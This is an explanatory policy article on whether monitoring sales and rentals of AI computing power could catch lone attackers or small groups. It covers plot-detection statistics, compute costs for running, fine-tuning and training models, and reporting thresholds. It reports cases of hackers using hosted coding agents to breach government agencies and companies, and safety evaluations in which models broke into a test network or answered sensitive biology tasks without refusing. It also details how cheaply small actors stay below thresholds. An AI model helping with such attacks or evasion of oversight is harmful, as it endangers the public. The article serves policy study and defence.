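# Monitoring purchases of AI computing power to detect lone actors and small groups planning misuse

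## Why anyone would watch purchases of computing power

Monitoring purchases of computing power is a proposed way to find people who plan to use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, before they act. Companies that sell AI chips or rent out computers would check who their customers are and report some of them to an authority. Most of the measures under discussion were prompted by worries about large AI developers and rival states. It is much less clear whether they could also find a lone actor, meaning a person who plans and prepares harm without direction or material help from others, or a small group, meaning two to about ten people outside any known organisation.

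Monitoring purchases of computing power appeals because security services find most plots through the people in them, which is harder when someone plans alone.

### Finding plots through people

An officer who knows of one suspect can find out who the suspect phones, who sends the suspect money and who travelled the same route, and can try to place an informant among them. This approach, called group-based intelligence, has a good record against groups. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017), a brief from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Police, intelligence agencies or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of them. The main reason was surveillance in 36.2% of the foiled plots, an informant in 28.7%, a tip-off from the community in 13.8% and a tip-off from family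 in 3.2%. Of the 114 plots with enough information to judge, 61 came to light at the earliest stage coded, when the plotters were communicating their intent.

Nearly all of these methods depend on the plotter having contact with someone else. Intercepts can't reveal a plan that a person never discusses, and an informant needs a group to join. Travel gives people away when they go, or try to go, where an organisation trains or fights. Researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, counted 25 plots between January 2014 and June 2019 that involved people who had tried to leave Europe for Syria. A money transfer is suspicious only if the person at the other end is of interest to investigators. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU police agency Europol, lists donations, crowdfunding, informal money-transfer networks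 and salaries among the ways terrorists raise and move funds. A person who pays for everything out of wages need not send a suspicious payment to anyone.

Insurers, who have to price the risk, have tried to estimate how much easier a plot is to detect as more people join it. A 2011 article in the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 described a cell's combined contacts as a target that grows with each member, because any contact may lead to an intercept, an informant or a tip-off. Canadian Underwriter's *The larger the terrorist cells, the easier to foil the plot* (2010) reported estimates by Gordon Woo, a consultant at the risk-modelling firm RMS. Assuming three to ten outside contacts per member, Woo put the chance that the authorities stop a plot at 26% for one person, 78% for five and 95% for ten.

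Those three figures fit a single formula. If each member independently carries a 26% risk of giving the plot away, the chance that a cell of *n* people is detected is 1 minus 0.74 to the power *n*. The formula gives 45% for two people and 59% for three, so a group of three is more likely than not to be caught. These figures come from an insurance model, however, and the risks are hardly independent among real plotters, because they share friends and chat groups. The chance of detection would therefore rise more slowly with group size than the formula predicts.

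In the United States, plots by lone actors have also succeeded more often than plots overall. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson classed 14% of the plots they studied as the work of true "lone wolves", who had neither outside guidance nor face-to-face contact with people they took for fellow believers. Among the clear and possible lone wolves, 63.2% had some success, compared with about a fifth of all plots (25 of 121). The choice of weapon must explain some of that gap, because the successful attacks included more armed assaults and the foiled ones more bombings, and a simple attack leaves less to discover beforehand.

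In the START data, two thirds of the plots involved one person, but only 14% involved a true lone wolf. Most of the other solo plotters had taken guidance from someone or met someone they trusted, who in the sting cases was an undercover officer. RUSI (2016), a London defence think tank, built a database of 120 lone actors to test the assumption that they evade the usual "tripwires". Later studies found that many had let something slip to people around them. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, still finds agreement in the literature that lone actors are harder to catch than members of groups.

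Lone actors and small groups also take up a growing share of security services' work. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, Ken McCallum (2025), the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said officers were mostly occupied with individuals and small groups, where larger networks had once been the norm. Europol counted 22 completed terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, 12 of them by lone actors. Completed attacks give a skewed picture, though. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) presents nearly two decades of Norwegian records of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, and counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of that activity. The authorities kept foiling large attacks that networks were planning. The shift towards individuals is therefore partly a sign that intelligence aimed at groups works, and that the remaining attacks are of a kind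 it was not designed to detect.

### Watching an input instead

A person with no accomplices still needs information and supplies, and seeking them can reveal the plan. Europol reports that two young men in Belgium were detected in September 2025 through their internet searches for ways to make explosives, without anyone in a network informing on them. Input monitoring applies the same idea to purchases by having sellers watch who buys something the plan requires.

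Monitoring purchases can work only if the plan requires the monitored input. Nine of the twelve lone attackers in Europol's count used a blade, and monitoring sales of chemicals or computers would not have found them. The input must also be hard to substitute, or a buyer who faces a check can simply choose a different product. There should be few suppliers, because each one has to know the rule, train staff and bother to report, and a single careless supplier can undermine the others' efforts.

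The fourth condition, and the easiest to underrate, is that people rarely buy the input for innocent reasons. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and a seller's test flags 99 in 100 such people but also wrongly flags one in 100 innocent customers. Out of a million customers, the test flags about 10,000, of whom at most one is planning an attack. These numbers are invented, but whenever the base rate (the share of customers who plan serious harm) is tiny, even a very good test produces mostly false alarms, and each one takes up an investigator's time.

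Plutonium and highly enriched uranium meet all four conditions. A nuclear weapon needs one or the other, few plants make them, and private individuals have no everyday use for a kilogram of either. The chemicals used in home-made bombs meet fewer of the conditions, because farmers and hairdressers also buy them.

### What there is to buy

Compute is short for computing power, which a buyer can own as hardware or rent as time on someone else's. AI models do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number it used. An accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic quickly. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), related to the chips that draw the pictures in video games. Cloud rental, also called infrastructure as a service (IaaS),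 means paying for time on accelerators in another company's data centre and choosing what software to run on them.

How much computing power a would-be attacker has to buy depends on where the AI model comes from. Very few people could train a capable model from nothing, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are publicly available. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples the user chooses, costs a small fraction of what the original training did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS expect terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial products and freely available tools rather than advanced systems they build themselves. On 26 May 2026, they counted 368,944 downloadable text-generating models on one model-sharing site,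 Hugging Face.

That forecast already limits what purchase monitoring could detect. Someone who types questions into a commercial chatbot buys no compute, because the model runs on the chatbot company's machines. According to CSIS, Indian investigators allege in their charges over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi that the main accused learned from YouTube and ChatGPT. No chip seller or cloud company would have had anything to report. Purchase monitoring applies only to people who run or alter a model themselves. They have a reason to do so, since commercial services try to refuse dangerous requests, while many developers of downloadable models have had little incentive to build in such limits.

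Nobody outside the security services can say how many lone actors and small groups are planning to misuse AI. MI5's chief, McCallum, announced in October 2026 that the service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He named AI-assisted biological weapons as the greatest concern in this field, though one "not yet realized", as quoted in News' *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* (2026). Analysts at CSIS expect only a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers, because stress, inexperience and the difficulty of laboratory work will defeat many plans whatever software the planner has. If they are right, the case for monitoring compute purchases rests on a small number of very bad outcomes and the lack of a better way to detect them in advance.

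### From a census of hardware to a watch on large developers

The proposal to monitor AI's inputs goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI. They expected AI to enable more people to carry out a given attack. They listed several topics for further research, including whether governments could and should monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI. An appendix treated hardware as the obvious candidate and cited two precedents, the monitoring of fissile materials and of chemical plants under arms-control agreements. No major public effort to survey the world's computing resources existed at the time. The report suggested that a public or semi-public database would help show where offensive and defensive capabilities were likely to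 be, and would be useful groundwork if governments later wanted to limit how people used hardware.

They had in mind something closer to a census than to a list of suspicious customers. But one of their questions, whether to count video game consoles, bears directly on the problem of the lone buyer. Consoles then held a large share of the world's total computing power and played little part in AI. Counting them would cover millions of households that want to play games, but a scheme that leaves them out depends on consumer hardware staying useless to someone planning misuse.

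Later proposals mostly avoided that choice by looking at the other end of the market. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argued for compute governance, the use of compute as a lever for AI policy. They said four features make compute governable. It is detectable, since training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that nobody can acquire or run inconspicuously. It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip from someone far more easily than it can keep a file from them. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated in a handful of companies.

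This list overlaps with the four conditions for input monitoring only in the small number of suppliers, and even there Heim and colleagues mainly mean the firms that design and make advanced chips, which are far fewer than the shops that sell them. Detectability, as they describe it, depends on size, so it applies to a warehouse full of chips but not to a single chip in a desktop computer. Nothing on the list corresponds to the rarity of innocent purchases, because that question hardly comes up for large developers when a regulator can telephone every company that orders ten thousand accelerators.

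Heim and colleagues advised governments to exclude small-scale compute altogether, largely to protect privacy and civil liberties. They also conceded that compute may be the wrong tool for governing specialised models that are dangerous despite being small. Their example was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to build, about a hundredth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 took, and a rule that covered models of that size would also cover many harmless ones. They expected the problem to grow, since better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires. Using these measures against lone actors therefore means applying them where some of their leading advocates advised against it.

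### Three instruments

Policy debates often conflate three measures that are triggered by different events. Banks have to do all three: report large cash payments, report suspicious payments, and check the identity of anyone who opens an account.

Threshold reporting requires anyone who exceeds a set amount of compute to tell an authority or obtain a licence. A US executive order of October 2023 applied such a rule to AI developers, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any model had needed up to then. Sellers and developers only have to count operations, so the rule is easy to follow and leaves little room for dispute, but it provides no information about anyone below the threshold.

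Under supplier vigilance, a seller who thinks a purchase looks wrong files a suspicious-transaction report, however small the order. A seller can in principle report someone buying a single chip, but only if they notice something odd about the sale, which requires some idea of what an ordinary sale looks like.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check begins when a customer opens an account. The supplier establishes who the customer is and, in stronger versions, what the purchase is for. A 2023 proposal would extend the practice from banking to cloud companies. Heim and colleagues would apply it only to direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud compute. This would spare ordinary users the intrusion, but it would also leave small customers unidentified.

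If someone with no criminal record rents one accelerator for a weekend, threshold reporting will not alert any authority. Under supplier vigilance, an authority will hear of the rental only if the cloud company notices something strange. A KYC rule that covers small accounts would put the customer's name on file, but that helps only if investigators already have a reason to ask for it or if it matches a list of known suspects. A person whom group-based intelligence has missed is unlikely to be on that list.

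## How much computing power a small actor needs

Whether any of these measures could catch someone depends on how much compute the plan requires. A lone actor or small group can get access to an AI model in four ways, ordered here from least to most compute: opening an account with a company that hosts a model, running a downloaded model, fine-tuning a downloaded model, or training a new one from scratch. Only training from scratch requires a large purchase, and a small actor has little reason to attempt it.

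### An account with a hosted model

Someone who uses a hosted model, such as a commercial chatbot, pays the developer a subscription or usage fees and does not buy computing power. If the developer rents its machines from a cloud company, the developer is the customer, so the cloud company's identity checks would identify only the developer.

Even a difficult cyberattack can cost little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network without deliberately leaving a way in. A third, older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The faster of the two successful models, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, a sum that would not stand out on a card statement. A paying customer could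 not count on the same result, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no human team was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

People planning violence have mostly used AI by asking chatbots questions. *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by an analyst at a Washington think tank, says police called the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. In February 2026 a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before the attack. The Delhi bombing is a similar case. None of these accounts mentions buying compute.

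Hackers have used hosted models much more heavily. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group broke into nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the security firm Gambit found that the group typed more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 executed commands. Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The stolen data included 195 million identities with tax records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026), Claude refused some requests, and both companies banned the accounts involved. The models ran entirely on machines that Anthropic and OpenAI had already paid for.

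In June 2026, the malware researchers OALABS published the case that comes closest to the lone actor in this debate. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, one man with almost no hacking skill broke into at least 14 companies, using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in more than 1,000 sessions. He ran both tools from a server he had already broken into, using an installation of Claude copied from someone else. He therefore neither bought nor rented the machine he worked from, and the models ran in their developers' data centres. He was discovered when the server's owner, who knew the researchers, noticed the intrusion and gave them the hacker's working folder. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that the researchers could identify him as a young man from Ethiopia because he had asked Claude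 to edit his CV.

IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50. Even if all of that had been spent on computing power, it would have paid for about 11 hours on one data-centre chip at a large rental company's list price. A month later, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026), Google's researchers confirmed that an AI system had stolen thousands of logins in under six hours with barely any human involvement. It is unclear whether a small group was responsible, so the theft can't be counted as a small-actor case, but it shows how little labour such an operation now takes.

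None of these cases began with a purchase of computing power, so purchase monitoring would not have caught any of them. But the sample is biased toward hosted services, which keep logs that their staff can search and describe to the press. Someone who runs a model on a computer at home leaves no such record with any company, and investigators who find the results of the crime may never learn which model produced them. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that small actors avoid using their own hardware.

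### Running a downloaded model

A person who wants to avoid the developer's logs and refusals can download an open-weight model and run it. The usual obstacle is memory, since the chip has to hold the model's parameters to run it. Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 28 billion parameters. At full precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the model needs about 56 gigabytes, more than any gaming card holds. Storing each parameter in four bits shrinks the model to a 17-gigabyte file that fits on a consumer laptop, according to *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop*, an article on a commercial security site. The chip maker AMD (2026) advertises that one of its 32-gigabyte graphics cards can run the model.

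The only purchase this requires is one graphics card or one good laptop. Many people who might misuse a model already own a suitable machine for games or work, so monitoring would find no purchase.

Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, is much better than its size suggests. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on that index, a widely used composite of tests. It came one point behind two much larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20, apparently on a revised and harder version of the index, where the median for open models of roughly that size is 11. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has since released a newer small model.

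Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compared the best open models that could run on the same laptop, a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, from May 2024 to May 2026. The top score rose 4.7-fold. The laptop's owner could have gained this improvement by downloading newer models, without making any purchase that a hardware seller could report.

The largest open models still need several data-centre chips to run. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 380 gigabytes, while Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of computing power in this field, holds 80. A user would need at least five H100s, which in practice means renting a machine with eight. Few people would do that when companies host the same open models and charge by the amount of text. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated that a long simulated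 hacking test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with $85 for Anthropic's closed models. A customer who pays this way leaves a record with the hosting company but never rents a chip.

### What four simulated campaigns would need

A model that fits on a laptop might still be too slow for a large campaign. Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, tested this in *Small models, big threats* by estimating how much hardware four kinds of digital harm would take. The estimates cover only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

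Puri first measured how quickly the model size needed for a given score has fallen. Puri downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For a given average score, Puri then took the models that had beaten it by each date and used the 25th percentile of their sizes, which is near the small end of the group. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The study's web sources date from May 2025, so that year ended well before the paper appeared in January 2026. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%.

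Puri modelled each of the four campaigns on a real one, so that the scale would not be arbitrary:

- **Disinformation:** about 65,000 posts in two weeks, the output of a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts around the Brexit referendum.
- **Phishing:** about ten e-mails to each of 1,000 employees, the approximate workforce of the network equipment company Ubiquiti when it lost more than $46 million to impostors in 2015.
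- **Voice cloning:** a fraudulent phone call in which software has to transcribe the victim's words, compose an answer and speak it within a second or two.
- **Deepfakes:** about 100,000 fake nude images, a number based on downloads of the 2019 program DeepNude.

To find the compute each would need, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured the operations and memory traffic needed to produce each piece of output. Puri multiplied these figures by the number of pieces and divided by the time available to get the speed an attacker's hardware would have to reach, then repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and deadlines. Finally, Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for unknown extra work, such as researching victims, and cut the lower estimates tenfold to allow for more efficient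 software.

For every campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could cover a large part of the resulting range. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for all four campaigns. Puri put the price of ten at a few thousand dollars on eBay. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the chip market, noted in October that the V100 could still run some mid-size language models and that sellers had begun to charge about $200 more for the version with more memory.

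A rough check on the disinformation campaign supports the result. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. Puri's largest case has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a model with 30 billion parameters, which comes to 6×10<sup>17</sup> operations. An H100 working at a good rate would do that in 25 minutes. Generating text often uses a chip inefficiently, but even at a fiftieth of that rate the job would take less than one day of the campaign's two weeks.

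Puri estimated the compute behind five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that each needs more than any of the campaigns, so if regulators lowered their thresholds enough to catch the campaigns, they would also catch these uses. Training a recommendation engine took 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, and four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car took 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. A day of screening e-mail for a company of 1,000 people and a day of transcribing calls in a 20-seat call centre took less than any of these.

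That conclusion is convincing for the recommendation engine but doubtful for the smallest jobs. By the two-operations rule, the disinformation campaign takes between 10<sup>16</sup> and 6×10<sup>17</sup> operations, while the study's estimate for the call centre is at most 10<sup>14</sup>. The e-mail figure also looks too low, since 1,000 people receiving 100 messages of 100 tokens each makes ten million tokens, and Puri counted 800,000. Neither problem justifies a lower threshold, because a limit strict enough to catch the botnet would also catch a biology laboratory running one batch of protein predictions, and there are far more laboratories than botnets.

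Puri acknowledges the larger weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so a rising score may overstate how useful the model is. Nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns, although some experiments suggest they are. In one that Puri cites, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The phishing case also assumes that the attacker has already got into the company's e-mail accounts, which may be the hardest part. All four campaigns consist of producing text, sound or pictures, and the study did not simulate a biological or chemical attack, the kind of misuse that worries security services most.

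Puri accepts the argument that compute limits at least keep harmful campaigns small, but only for threats that grow with computing power, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. For other threats, the amount of harm depends little on the amount of compute. Puri's example is someone who designs a deadly pathogen with very few operations.

### Fine-tuning and the price of rented chips

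Someone who finds a downloaded model inadequate can fine-tune it on examples of the task. To work out what this takes, or what any rental of chips can achieve, multiply four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the maker's figure for operations per second. Real jobs achieve only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision most training uses, so at 40% utilisation its effective speed is about 4×10<sup>14</sup>. Over thirty days, or 2,592,000 seconds, eight H100s yield 8 × 4×10<sup>14</sup> × 2,592,000, or about 8×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

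Running those eight chips for the month takes 5,760 chip-hours. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, so the month would cost about $26,000. Other suppliers charge less. The highest monthly rent for an H100 machine around Shanghai in September was 85,000 yuan, about $12,000, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. Buying such a machine cost 3.4 million yuan, about half a million dollars, although SMM had only one quote. A small group with savings could afford the rent but probably not the purchase price.

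Fine-tuning takes far less than a month. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token of text, compared with two for running a model. Fine-tuning a model of 27 billion parameters on ten million tokens, about as much text as in 75 to 100 novels, therefore takes 1.6×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in a little over an hour, for about $5. In practice, the job might need several chips at once, because training takes more memory than running a model, and a beginner would waste some attempts. Even 50 failed attempts would cost only about $250. A month on eight chips would be enough for about 5,000 such jobs.

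A fine-tuning job leaves behind a charge for a short cloud rental on someone's payment card, or nothing if the person uses a model small enough to train on a graphics card they own. The same SMM report quoted a price in China of 1.92 yuan an hour, less than 30 US cents, to rent an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

Only one person has to fine-tune a model, since anyone can then copy the result or rent it out. In 2024, Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors* described WormGPT and FraudGPT, criminal chatbots sold on the dark web that may have started as adaptations of GPT-J, a freely available model. Their customers paid for a service and bought no computing power themselves. The article warned that such models would fall below any threshold based on size.

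The price of renting an H100 for an hour rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Reports based on another company's data give different increases. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% since January, while the Russian report on old Nvidia cards gives 54%. Higher rents matter to a start-up that needs hundreds of chips, but they would add only a dollar or two to a $5 job.

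### Training from scratch

Training a general-purpose model from scratch is the only route that small actors can't afford. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, publishes estimates of the compute used to train well-known models. The table compares some of these estimates with the eight-chip machine, assuming the same effective speed and Nebius's price. It also includes AlphaFold 2, which Heim and colleagues give as an example of a small specialised model.

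| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10<sup>23</sup> | up to 1 year | up to $0.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2×10<sup>24</sup> | 42 years | $13 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10<sup>25</sup> | 210 years | $66 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10<sup>25</sup> | 650 years | $210 million |
| Grok 4 | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | 5,000 years | $1.6 billion |

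Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The costs leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and a customer renting thousands of chips would negotiate a lower price. None of this changes the conclusion for a lone actor. Even DeepSeek-V3.2, which needed a fraction of the compute of its American rivals, would cost millions of dollars to reproduce, and the supplier would notice the order. A lone actor would also have no reason to reproduce it, because DeepSeek releases the model's weights for free.

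Biological models are hard to monitor through purchases of computing power. At the table's upper limit, training AlphaFold 2 would cost more than most individuals could afford, but a small group with a few hundred thousand dollars could do it. The training would take a year on eight chips or a month on about a hundred, which would look much like the work of an ordinary biotechnology start-up. Running such a model takes far less computing power than training it. Puri's estimate for 559 protein structures is at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or about 40 minutes on a single H100. Fine-tuning falls in between. If it took a hundredth of AlphaFold 2's upper limit, a share chosen only for illustration, it would take less than four days on eight chips and cost about $3,000.

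A small actor may not need a specialised model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and hacking tasks. The model refused none of the sensitive biology tasks that the evaluators set. Doing well on such tasks is still far from making a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill that compute can't supply. A seller could watch for some of these.

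### How long a capability stays expensive

One argument for concentrating on large developers is that small actors will eventually get most capabilities, but only after governments and companies have had time to prepare. New abilities tend to appear first in the biggest closed models, which are very expensive to train and which outsiders can use only through an account that the developer can monitor or close. Cheaper models reach the same level later. In the meantime, governments and companies can find out what the new models do and prepare, for instance by using them to find and repair flaws in their own software. AISI calls this interval "preparation time". On this view, a regulator that tracks large training runs does not need to find the lone buyer of a graphics card, because it will already know what that buyer will be able to do next year.

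The argument's strength depends on the length of the interval, which several groups have tried to measure. Counting open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. That was slightly longer than the gap it had measured in October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On hacking tasks, AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that lag was six to ten months.

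Models that run on home computers take longer to catch up. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real delay may be somewhat longer because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests.

Averages can hide a wide gap in the most dangerous skills. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Developers can also widen the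 gap on purpose. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data for its next model, K3.1 Pro. That model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, and other developers are not bound to take the same precautions.

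If the lag that AISI measured holds, downloadable models will be able to break into networks like the one in its hardened test by about the middle of 2027, and models that can run on a gaming card will follow some months later. AISI says it is uncertain whether the lag will change. Its exact length matters less if open models are already extremely useful for many hacking tasks, as an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, says they are. Defenders gain little from having the newest capability first if attackers can still break in with last year's models.

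The delay also protects only against people who are unwilling or unable to use the closed models directly. The groups that attacked the Mexican agencies and the novice who breached 14 companies used hosted models that were on general sale, so they faced no delay as long as the developers failed to stop them.

A warning of four to twelve months is most useful where defenders can act quickly. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, though its customers may take much longer to install the repair. Defenders have no equivalent quick repair against a pathogen. Puri points out that designing and releasing one with AI's help may be much easier than using AI to develop a vaccine and get it to a whole population, even if the government doing so has vastly more computing power than the attacker. The warning is short for that kind of preparation.

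## Reporting thresholds and what falls below them

Governments designed the existing reporting thresholds to give early warning of what the largest AI developers are building. A threshold could also lead officials to a lone actor or small group, depending on what it counts, how low it is, and whether anyone adds up purchases made for the same plan.

### What a threshold counts

A threshold can apply to the total operations in one training run, to the speed of a cluster (a set of chips wired together to work on the same job), or to the chips someone owns.

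Regulators have mostly based reporting thresholds on the total computing power used in training, because it roughly indicates how capable the finished model will be. Developers calculate this figure themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime has an independent technical way to check it or to discover an undeclared training run. This weakness is tolerable with a large company, where hundreds of employees know what the company is training, but a lone actor planning an attack is the only person who could file the report.

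Computing speed is easier to verify, since an inspector can count the chips and look up the manufacturer's figures. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but thought both were too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

US export rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A seller can add up the TPP of any mix of chips in an order. The US threshold of November 2026 for cloud customers is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

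Rules also differ on when the report is due. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024. Developers and hardware providers above the thresholds would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Either timetable suits a training run that takes months, but someone who fine-tunes a model in an hour could finish long before the first quarterly report.

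### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set two thresholds besides the general one of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower. The order also covered any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links and a peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would complete a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after the Department of Commerce had proposed its rule.

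The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply from August 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

Two American states have their own laws, both with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

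The table compares these thresholds with the same rented machine as before, eight H100s at the same effective speed and price.

| Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Time on eight H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, biological models: 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Revoked January 2025 | 1 year | $0.3 million |
| EU AI Act: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | In force | 99 years | $31 million |
| US order, other models: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Revoked January 2025 | 990 years | $310 million |
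| California: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | In force | 990 years | $310 million |
| New York: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Takes effect January 2027 | 990 years | $310 million |
| US order, clusters: 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Revoked January 2025 | Needs about 100,000 H100s at once | $450,000 an hour |

No lone actor could reach any threshold now in force, and a small group could do so only with tens of millions of dollars. The one exception in the table is the biological threshold, which a well-funded small group could cross, but it lapsed with the order. While it applied, it would have missed a model the size of AlphaFold 2 and anyone who only ran or fine-tuned an existing biological model. The order required only companies to report models. It required both companies and individuals to report clusters, but no individual is likely to own 100,000 H100s.

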